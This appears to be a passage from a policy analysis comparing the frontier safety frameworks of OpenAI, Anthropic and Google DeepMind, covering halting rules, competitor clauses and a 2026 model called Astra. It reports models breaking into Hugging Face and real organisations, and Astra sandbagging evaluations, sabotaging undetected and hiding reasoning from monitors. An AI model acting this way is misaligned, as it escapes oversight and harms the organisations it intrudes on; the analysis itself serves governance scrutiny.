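Critics of such clauses often worry about a race to the bottom, in which each company relaxes its safeguards because another has done so. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival prevents the simplest version of this, because two companies that both follow the rule can't take turns undercutting each other.

A milder version is still possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a sixth enters the market and blocks 50%. Under OpenAI's rule, all five could drop to 51% if each decided that the effect on overall risk was small. If a seventh company then entered and blocked only 20%, they could drop again. The company with the weakest safeguards would determine how far the others could drop, and a new company could only lower that limit.

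The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on the baseline the company uses. After the first round, the world is already more dangerous, so a second reduction in safeguards adds less to a higher total. The competitor clause has no fixed baseline like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold. OpenAI could add one by measuring each reduction against the risk that would exist if none of the careful companies had relaxed their safeguards.

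Anthropic's appendix has a rule that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor has a better safeguard that is affordable, Anthropic has to try to match it. If several companies had that rule, one improvement could spread to all of them. The rule is weaker than it could be because Anthropic doesn't have to delay a release while it catches up.

#### Five negligible shares

The deepest problem is judging each company's contribution separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 1%, and that five companies are each considering weaker safeguards that would add 0.2 percentage points. If each company calls its share negligible and goes ahead, together they double the risk to 2%.

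| Company | Risk before its change | Risk after its change | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 20% |
| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | 17% |
| Third | 1.4% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 1.8% | 13% |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 11% |

Every company does the same amount of damage, but the later ones look less responsible for it because they compare themselves with a world that the earlier ones have already made worse. It also matters what counts as "negligible". If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, raising its probability by 0.2 percentage points adds 20,000 expected deaths. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe harm, so it would be strange to treat that increase as negligible.

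In this example, marginal-risk reasoning fails even by its own standard. Each company could prevent 20,000 expected deaths by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other four did. The mistake is to compare that number with the total and conclude that it is small.

The case is harder when the models are perfect substitutes. The first company to relax its safeguards adds the whole percentage point, because attackers can now get everything they need from its model, and the other four add nothing. Once all five have relaxed their safeguards, each can truthfully say that restoring its own would save nobody. But if all five restored them together, the whole percentage point would disappear.

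When the marginal-risk argument is correct, it is mainly an argument for an agreement between the companies or a law that covers them all. Anthropic recognised this in October 2024, when it tied any lowering of its safeguards to a serious effort to get the US government to regulate. Its current policy requires it to report on such efforts when it relies on the argument in a high-risk situation. The policy also defines marginal-risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable for one company acting alone, but not for all the companies acting together.

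OpenAI's competitor clause has no matching duty to seek regulation. But in a separate policy paper, OpenAI supports pacing frontier development through collective action among the leading labs and government measures that change incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier. If OpenAI made a real attempt at such an agreement a condition of using the clause, it would have to try to remove the competitive pressure before relaxing its own safeguards in response.

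Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a first step towards an agreement of this kind. If all five companies in the example made that promise and could check on one another, none would have a reason to relax its safeguards first. But the promise applies only while every relevant competitor is careful, so one company that refused to take part would release the other four. Similarly, under a rule like OpenAI's, one careless rival could allow them all to lower their safeguards.

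## What each company does when a model reaches a top threshold

OpenAI has a rule that makes it stop work when a model reaches Critical. Such a rule can set a company back more in a race than any single safeguard. Anthropic had one until February 2026, when it decided that one company shouldn't have to stop while others carried on. Google DeepMind has never firmly committed to one. OpenAI had to seriously consider its rule for the first time in August 2026, because of a model called Astra, which it released less than four weeks later.

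### The rules as written

Under version 2 of its framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three Tracked Categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

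The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is easier than building them. A company could write a demanding security standard in a week and need a year to meet it. The companion rule should apply during that year, but like the rule for releases, it depends on the undefined phrase "sufficiently minimize".

It is also unclear what the halt covers. "Development" might mean only further training of the model that reached Critical. It might also include testing that model, using it to write code inside the company, or training its successors. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it has to add safeguards but doesn't have to halt development.

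According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 framework limited deployment or development based on a model's level of risk. Version 2 dropped the ban on releasing models still rated above medium risk after mitigation, so OpenAI may release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards good enough.

Anthropic's old rule was the most detailed of the three. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. By version 2.2, in May 2025, if Anthropic couldn't immediately provide the safeguards a model needed, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the required security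 was in place.

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before its mitigations were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it had an alternative to stopping. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* nonetheless counted all three companies' policies as setting conditions for halting both development and deployment.

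Version 3.1 of Google's framework makes acceptable residual risk a condition of release and of some internal uses, but not of further training. Google can therefore keep training a model that has reached the cyber CCL before the safeguards for release are finished.

| Rule | Trigger | What has to stop | When work can resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic can't provide | Use of the model, and training of equally capable ones | The safeguards, or equally good interim measures, are in place |
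| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A model crosses the automated research threshold, and Anthropic leads or all close competitors are careful | Development and deployment, as needed | Anthropic has a strong enough safety argument, or the situation changes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A model is still critical after mitigation | All development except safety work | The grade falls |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A model is Critical | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
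| Google, version 3.1 | A model reaches a CCL or the stealth TCL | External release at a CCL, and high-risk internal use at AI research and misalignment levels | The governance function accepts the residual risk |

Google's approach makes sense for biological weapons, since a terrorist can't use a model that nobody has released or stolen. It makes less sense for cyberattacks, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and no malicious user was involved.

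### Why Anthropic gave up its pause

Anthropic justified the change in version 3.0 by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe.

The strength of this argument depends largely on how long the pause would last. The old rule had no time limit, so if a model had needed protection from the best state hackers, Anthropic might have had to stop for years. By then, its safety research might have had little bearing on the models that mattered. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI held back its largest training run for part of the summer of 2026 and was still among the leaders in the autumn.

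Critics can also answer that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. If every leading company refuses to stop because the others won't, each refusal helps excuse the next, much as with the five "negligible" shares of risk in the marginal-risk argument. A public promise to pause was one of the few ways a company acting alone could make this easier to escape, because rivals could slow down knowing that at least one competitor had to do the same in similar circumstances. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, or one that lapsed if nobody followed. It kept only its duties to delay when it is in the lead or when all its close competitors are careful.

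A better defence of removing the automatic pause is that it lets staff be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When the threshold is vague and crossing it means stopping, they have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't quite crossed it. Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research may be an example of this honesty, since the finding didn't require it to stop anything.

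Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the same finding could have required a pause in training. That version had a very similar threshold, two years' normal progress in one, and a model that reached it needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to withstand state-level thieves. If Anthropic couldn't provide this security or an equivalent, it would have had to restrict the model and pause the training of others like it. Anthropic might have argued that its finding rested on forecasts and that no existing model had reached the threshold, but it would still have had to address whether to pause. The current policy instead requires Anthropic to explain the risk and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

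OpenAI has proposed policies for collective action on pacing, which shows that it agrees with much of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it has kept a rule that applies only to itself. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that all the frontier companies have also signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. "Pacing" is a softer term than "pausing" because a company can claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed.

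### Astra, from the breach to the release

Two events slowed OpenAI down in the summer of 2026. In July, the breach of Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in the systems where OpenAI trains and tests its models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

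| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the July breach | Frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or tools that could reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | A more limited and secure way of running code, fairly soon afterwards |
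| 7 August | Astra activities that didn't meet new security controls | Astra activities that did |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra and cyber workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations, with safety work first in line for the new environments |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release, after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical |
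| 3 September | General access to the most advanced cyber abilities | Release to the public as GPT-6 Astra |

News coverage tended to treat the two events as one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical, and described the two-week pause as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. But OpenAI explained in September that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure, so the best-known pause of the summer was mainly a response to an accident rather than an application of the halting rule.

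The Astra finding had a narrower direct effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. In practice, work could continue once it met the new controls. The finding's effect on the large training run is harder to isolate, because by then OpenAI was raising its security and alignment requirements in response to both events.

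But OpenAI wrote on 18 August that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At about the same time, Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web.

#### The safeguards OpenAI added

Inside the company, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved versions of the model and monitored its use of tools. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. OpenAI restricted their use at first, then made them more widely available as coding agents. For the public release, it also used refusal training, monitoring and access limits.

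OpenAI's test results mostly support its decision to release Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face breach as the basis for a test where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

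OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In adversarial tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitoring is supposed to catch a model when its alignment fails, so it's a serious weakness if a misaligned model could avoid it.

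Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It cautioned that observing no failures didn't establish that the model was reliable across settings. This caution also applies to the perfect score on the Hugging Face test.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

OpenAI didn't halt all development of Astra. Whether the framework required it to depends on when Astra became Critical.

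OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, four days after restarting the large training run. If the duty to halt begins with a designation, OpenAI could say that it had already specified the necessary safeguards by then and so did not have to halt the run. On this reading, a company can avoid a halt by completing its safeguards before its assessment.

If the duty begins when a model has the ability, OpenAI probably fell short of the literal wording. Later evaluations confirmed what OpenAI had suspected on 7 August, Astra is unlikely to have gained all of that ability in between, and OpenAI allowed some training and testing to continue throughout. OpenAI could reply that it met the rule's purpose because it specified stricter controls on 7 August and let only compliant work continue. That reply is fair for the period after 7 August, but it doesn't cover any work OpenAI did on Astra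 just before then, when the model may already have been Critical without anyone knowing.

This last problem is hard to solve with any halting rule, because a company can stop only after it notices the danger. For example, The Next Web reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

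#### The missing Critical standard

It's also debatable whether OpenAI ever specified a Critical standard. For High, the framework has an appendix of illustrative safeguards and a list of security controls, but there was nothing comparable for Critical when OpenAI made its finding. OpenAI described its stricter controls in blog posts in August, and on 1 September it said its safeguards had to cover two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It may have a fuller standard internally.

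The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, have anyone else approve it, or add it to the framework, so outsiders have almost no way to show that the condition for ending the halt wasn't met. One could reasonably conclude that OpenAI complied, but mainly because the rule requires little that outsiders can check.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. Sixteen months later, when it suspected that Astra had reached that level, the framework was still at version 2. OpenAI then designated and released Astra under that version.

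OpenAI had only said that it expected to make the update, so this wasn't a breach. It was still an important failure, because the Critical rule was a placeholder that told OpenAI to stop and write the requirements once a model reached that level. The planned update was the chance to write them earlier. OpenAI also had some warning, since it had deployed its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before the Astra finding. Instead, it worked out the requirements in a few weeks, with a very capable model awaiting release. That makes it harder to set a standard that the model can't meet.

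It is unclear whether staffing contributed to this. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists, but according to Axios, several senior safety staff left around that time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

Even so, OpenAI acted on its suspicion within a day, told the public, and accepted delays that its framework arguably didn't require. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She sees pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which doesn't have to involve a fixed delay. By that measure, the 27 days between the announcement and the release matter less than whether the safeguards were ready. OpenAI, which makes that decision under its framework, judged that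 they were.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic had faced a similar decision, at a lower threshold, before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Opus 4 was the first model it released with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't determined that the model could do so. In one small trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

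OpenAI applied the same standard of evidence to Astra on 7 August, but Anthropic didn't have to pause. It had published the outline of its ASL-3 standard well in advance and had the protections ready by the release date. These protections included filters against misuse for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and more than a hundred security controls to protect the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day, was less capable and stayed at ASL-2.

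OpenAI did much the same as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In June 2025, before it had designated any model as High, it described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. Both companies seem to have found it much easier to act on a suspicion that a model had reached a threshold when they already knew what they would have to do.

However, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic released Opus 4 eight days later, on 22 May. Under the previous wording, if Anthropic couldn't meet the standard, it would have had to adopt equally good interim measures or hold the model back.

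### Anthropic's models in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had partly switched positions. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called the contrast "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

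Anthropic may well have been right on the substance. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But the statement can't show that Anthropic passed a test like the one OpenAI faced, because Anthropic's policy no longer had one. Apart from the duties that depend on what competitors are doing, nothing in the policy would have required Anthropic to pause because of a model's abilities.

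Cyber ability is the clearest example, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking. The policy wouldn't have required Anthropic to halt anything if a Claude model had matched Astra in August. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations. Axios notes that the models didn't escape from a sandbox, because staff had accidentally given them internet access. That makes the incident less alarming as evidence of what the models could do, but it raises more concern about how well Anthropic controlled its tests.

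Anthropic can still choose to stop, and a voluntary pause could be longer and better planned than a compulsory one. But if employees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the public think the company should pause and the chief executive disagrees, they can't cite a rule that requires it.

### Gemini at the alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's best-documented cases involve models that came close to a CCL. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cyber CCL but not the CCL itself. It thought a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, so it decided to test its models' cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on mitigations. It didn't stop developing or offering the model.

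Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL. Google DeepMind judged that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to justify the alert and needed further evaluation. The company released the model to paying subscribers with additional precautions.

Google followed its procedure in both cases, as far as outsiders can tell. An alert threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare, and Google used it to start work on safeguards before it was certain that it needed them. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision for models that appear likely to cross a threshold.

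But the procedure is easy to satisfy. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that when a model reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind only had to get a response plan approved internally. The plan didn't have to include a pause, and Google DeepMind didn't have to publish it. So these cases are weak evidence of what Google would do with a model whose cyber capabilities matched Astra's.

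### How much the written rules changed

The rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 worked best. Anthropic had described in advance what ASL-3 required, applied the standard when it was only unsure about the model, and had the protections running on the day of the release. OpenAI hadn't written the standard on which the halt in its Critical rule depended, although the word "halt" makes that rule sound tougher. A detailed rule probably protects the public better than one that sounds stricter but leaves out the details.

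Still, even a detailed rule lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it. It also dropped its promise to pause, and less than nine months later announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. OpenAI announced a rewrite eleven days after it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. One innocent explanation is that companies learn what a rule should contain only as their models get close to the threshold. But commercial pressure is also greatest at that point, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule to improve it or to avoid it, so promises about abilities still several years away deserve less trust than promises about the next release.

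The text of OpenAI's framework probably made some difference. It gave the company a public name for what it had found, "Critical", which journalists, employees and regulators could look up. Once OpenAI had written that it couldn't rule out Critical, carrying on as before would have been embarrassing. Anthropic would have had no equivalent word for a similar discovery about hacking. However, the breach of Hugging Face gave OpenAI another strong reason to slow down, so nobody can tell how it would have treated Astra without the breach.

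A company's staff may influence its response as much as its written framework does. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

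OpenAI could make its halting rule much easier to check in the rewrite. The halt could begin when the company can't rule out Critical, which is when it began to act on Astra. The rule could list the kinds of work that must stop, including training later versions, and require OpenAI to publish the conditions for restarting, except details that would help attackers. In Astra's case, OpenAI would have published those conditions in early August, and an outside assessor could have checked them before the large training run restarted on the 28th.

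## Which design ideas passed between the companies

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model became too capable for its safety measures. Three months later, OpenAI published its own limits on developing models it rated critical. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, as the dates suggest, or both companies may have got it from METR, which was already proposing policies of this kind that year. The origins of many other features shared by the three frameworks are also unclear, and the companies rarely explain them. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI traces only two features to another company.

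### How to tell borrowing from coincidence

A company borrows an idea when it adopts it because someone else had it first. Outsiders can't read the drafts, so they have to rely on published texts, which offer four kinds of evidence:

- acknowledgement, where the company names its source
- precedence, where another company published the idea earlier, in similar words or with similar conditions
- a common source, such as a research group or a law, that both companies probably used
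- resemblance, where two features look alike but differ enough in wording or purpose that chance could explain it

The order in which the companies published an idea doesn't reliably show who thought of it first, because the companies talk to one another. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. OpenAI lists the forum among its sources of feedback when it decides which risks to track, and Google cites the forum's technical reports. One company could therefore suggest an idea in a meeting and another could publish it first.

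| Idea | Earliest firm version among the three | Later versions | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger safeguards at set thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Common source |
| New tests whenever effective computing power grows by a set multiple | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Precedence |
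| Threshold for AI research | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024; Anthropic, October 2024 | Resemblance |
| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Acknowledgement |
| Lower safeguards if a rival is careless | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Precedence |
| A structured argument that a model is safe | Anthropic, October 2024, for misalignment | Google DeepMind, February 2025; OpenAI, September 2026, as an aspiration | Common source |
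| RAND's security levels | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, by July 2026 | Common source |
| The label "tracked" | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google, April 2026 | Resemblance |

### What OpenAI acknowledges

In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI writes that its adoption of capability and safeguards reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". Anthropic had introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report six months earlier, and OpenAI's names are almost identical, so this is the clearest case of borrowing between the three companies, although "parallels" does not necessarily mean that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic. Anthropic has since replaced both reports with its Risk Report, but OpenAI still uses the earlier design.

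OpenAI's other acknowledgement is to Meta, whose framework came out two months before version 2. OpenAI writes that Meta's document partly informed its five criteria for Tracked Categories, but four of the five closely follow Meta's. Meta required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI changed "catastrophic" to "severe" and added a fifth criterion, that the risk must be measurable. Of the five, measurability makes it hardest to set a threshold for a danger like deception.

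Google's acknowledgement is broader and less informative. A single footnote cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on their frameworks, along with METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK government. This shows that Google's staff knew these documents, but not which provisions they took from them.

### What the dates suggest

The competitor clause is the most likely case of unacknowledged borrowing by OpenAI. Anthropic's footnote on lowering its safeguards appeared in October 2024, six months before OpenAI's clause. Both provisions apply when another developer lacks equivalent safeguards, and both require a public acknowledgement. OpenAI added its clause in the same version of the framework in which it said it had learned from "updated frameworks from industry peers", giving the two reports only as an example. It probably took the clause from Anthropic too, then dropped the duty to lobby for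 regulation and added a promise to stay more protective than the rival.

October 2024 is the better date for the idea OpenAI adopted, although *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, implies an earlier one. It says Anthropic's policy has always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. That is a generous description of the 2023 version, which made an exception only for an emergency.

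The companies also shared a rule about when to test, but each set a different threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. OpenAI, which seems to have taken this measure from Anthropic, chose a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind later aimed for sixfold. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2023 version, argued that OpenAI's shorter interval was safer. It cited evidence that learning from examples in a prompt, an important ability, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power, so a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. OpenAI dropped the trigger in version 2, which ties testing to deployments instead.

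The thresholds for AI research are weaker evidence that ideas passed between the companies. OpenAI graded the ability to do AI research from December 2023, but only as one part of model autonomy. Google DeepMind gave it separate thresholds in May 2024, for accelerating AI research and for automating it. Anthropic added a threshold that October and split it in two on 31 March 2025. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category fifteen days later, which left very little time to copy Anthropic's published text. The standards behind the thresholds also differ widely, so the companies more likely had the same concern than copied each other's text.

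Anthropic may have borrowed the idea of making industry-wide recommendations from Google DeepMind. In February 2025, Google DeepMind began recommending security levels for the whole field. A year later, Anthropic divided its policy into its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Both companies argue that one developer's precautions achieve little if the others don't take them. Anthropic doesn't credit Google and had its own reasons for the change, so the only evidence of borrowing is that Google's recommendations came first.

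### Safety cases, security levels and "tracked"

Safety cases came from outside AI, as Feakins and colleagues note. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed them for AI companies in October 2024, arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That same month, Anthropic's policy began to call for an "affirmative case" about misaligned models. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic had to use this case to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" four months later.

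OpenAI adopted the idea gradually. Version 2 organises safeguards around claims and evidence and refers once to a "Safeguards case", but it doesn't require a full argument connecting the claims to the evidence. When OpenAI began using the term for training runs in September 2026, it credited other safety-critical industries rather than its rivals. That is probably fair, because the idea was well known in AI safety by then.

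The RAND Corporation's security levels are an even clearer case of a common source. Google cites RAND's report directly and notes that RAND didn't design its scale for the dangers of automated AI research, but uses it there anyway because it is the most useful reference available. Anthropic's use of SL4 therefore isn't evidence that it borrowed from Google. OpenAI instead aligned its security practices with general standards such as ISO 27001 and the US government's FedRAMP. Companies in many industries use these standards, which may explain why OpenAI's list doesn't specify which attackers those practices should stop.

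Google's term "Tracked Capability Levels" resembles OpenAI's "Tracked Categories", but the likeness may well be chance. "Tracked" is an ordinary word for something a company keeps measuring, and Microsoft's framework also refers to a "tracked capability". A Tracked Category is a whole field, such as cybersecurity, while a Tracked Capability Level is a point on a scale within a field. Google does, however, cite the page on which OpenAI announced its Tracked Categories in a footnote.

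In substance, Google's new tier is closer to the medium grade that OpenAI dropped a year earlier, except that reaching it triggers new duties.

### METR, governments and the shared outline

METR says it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, before any company had published one. OpenAI supports this account in its compliance document, writing that its approach draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies "first introduced by METR". It doesn't mention this in the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post responding to the 2023 version, called the framework an "RSP-y thing" and praised the general approach, though its author later worried that OpenAI had set the thresholds too high.

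The UK government also encouraged the companies to adopt such frameworks. Before its AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, it published a guide to emerging safety practices that included "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced its plan for a preparedness framework in its update for the summit. The guide, Anthropic's policy and METR's proposal all appeared within a few months of each other, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which influenced its framework most.

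The basic design predates the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and Google DeepMind published its first one four days before the summit began. The commitments helped spread the design to other companies. Four more developers joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

METR's survey compares those twelve policies:

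| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full testing of a model's abilities | 7 |

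Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements in their frameworks. The first three companies' frameworks therefore have more in common with one another than with many later ones, which is consistent with a shared origin.

But the survey records whether an element is present, not where it came from or how strong it is. For example, METR lists cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had only promised to investigate that capability and hadn't set a threshold for it. A table that counts this promise alongside OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds makes the companies look more alike than they are.

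### What the law added

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Those laws now influence the companies too, because the companies write documents to satisfy them.

The EU's code of practice requires a "systemic risk acceptance determination", a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section with exactly that title, and version 3.1 of Google's framework has one called "Risk Acceptance Determination". The two companies are unlikely to have invented such an awkward phrase independently. Some of OpenAI's most specific promises also follow the code, including one to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

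#### The return of persuasion

The law also changed which dangers OpenAI covers. OpenAI graded persuasion as a risk from 2023 but removed the category in April 2025, arguing that it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and thought that the need for help from the rest of society didn't excuse OpenAI. In July 2025, the final version of the EU's code listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and OpenAI's compliance document covered all four risks in May 2026.

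Persuasion returned to OpenAI's published rules after thirteen months, but in a much weaker form. The 2023 framework had four tiers for it. The compliance document describes no tiers and states only that OpenAI's approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The code, as METR quotes it, calls for measurable tiers for every identified risk. Google's exploratory threshold is vague, but it at least describes an ability that a model could have.

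OpenAI's rules changed more on loss of control. In the compliance document, OpenAI sets out three tiers that combine autonomy with deception. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations and under heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model can do the work of a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory, but the tiers give outsiders a description to compare with test results, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't.

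#### Old grades under new names

For cyber and biological weapons, OpenAI mostly reused its own thresholds. Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Tier 1 for CBRN includes models that help no more than a search engine and models that give experts minor help, which OpenAI would have graded low and medium under its first framework. OpenAI dropped those lower grades as unnecessary, but a year later it had brought back a version of them because the code requires tiers.

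This reuse has created a problem because the code calls for at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, and OpenAI's highest cyber tier describes the same abilities. Unless OpenAI has added a fourth tier since May, it has no cyber tier that Astra hasn't reached.

The legal definition of harm is also much broader. The compliance document covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which closely follows California's law. An attack that killed 200 people would count under that definition but would fall well short of the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework.

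#### The rivals' compliance documents

Anthropic separated its voluntary policy from its legal one before OpenAI did. TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era* dates Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to December 2025, five months before OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and says OpenAI made the same split. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, since both companies faced the same law and a separate document is an obvious way to keep legal duties apart from voluntary ones. Microsoft already had a document with the same name as OpenAI's.

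Anthropic's compliance document covers cyber offence, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. The law therefore seems to have filled a gap at Anthropic, much as it did for manipulation at OpenAI. The voluntary policies alone don't show the full range of dangers that both companies have to address.

TensorFeed found no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of Google's framework probably serves as both its voluntary framework and its compliance document, which would explain its glossary, its section on governance and its more detailed account of risk management. A single document is easier to follow, but it also gives Google a reason to word its voluntary promises carefully, since a regulator might try to enforce them.

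TensorFeed welcomes the split between legal duties and voluntary commitments because a company can edit a voluntary framework the night before a launch but can't quietly abandon duties written into law. A company can still change promises left in the voluntary document, such as OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical threshold.

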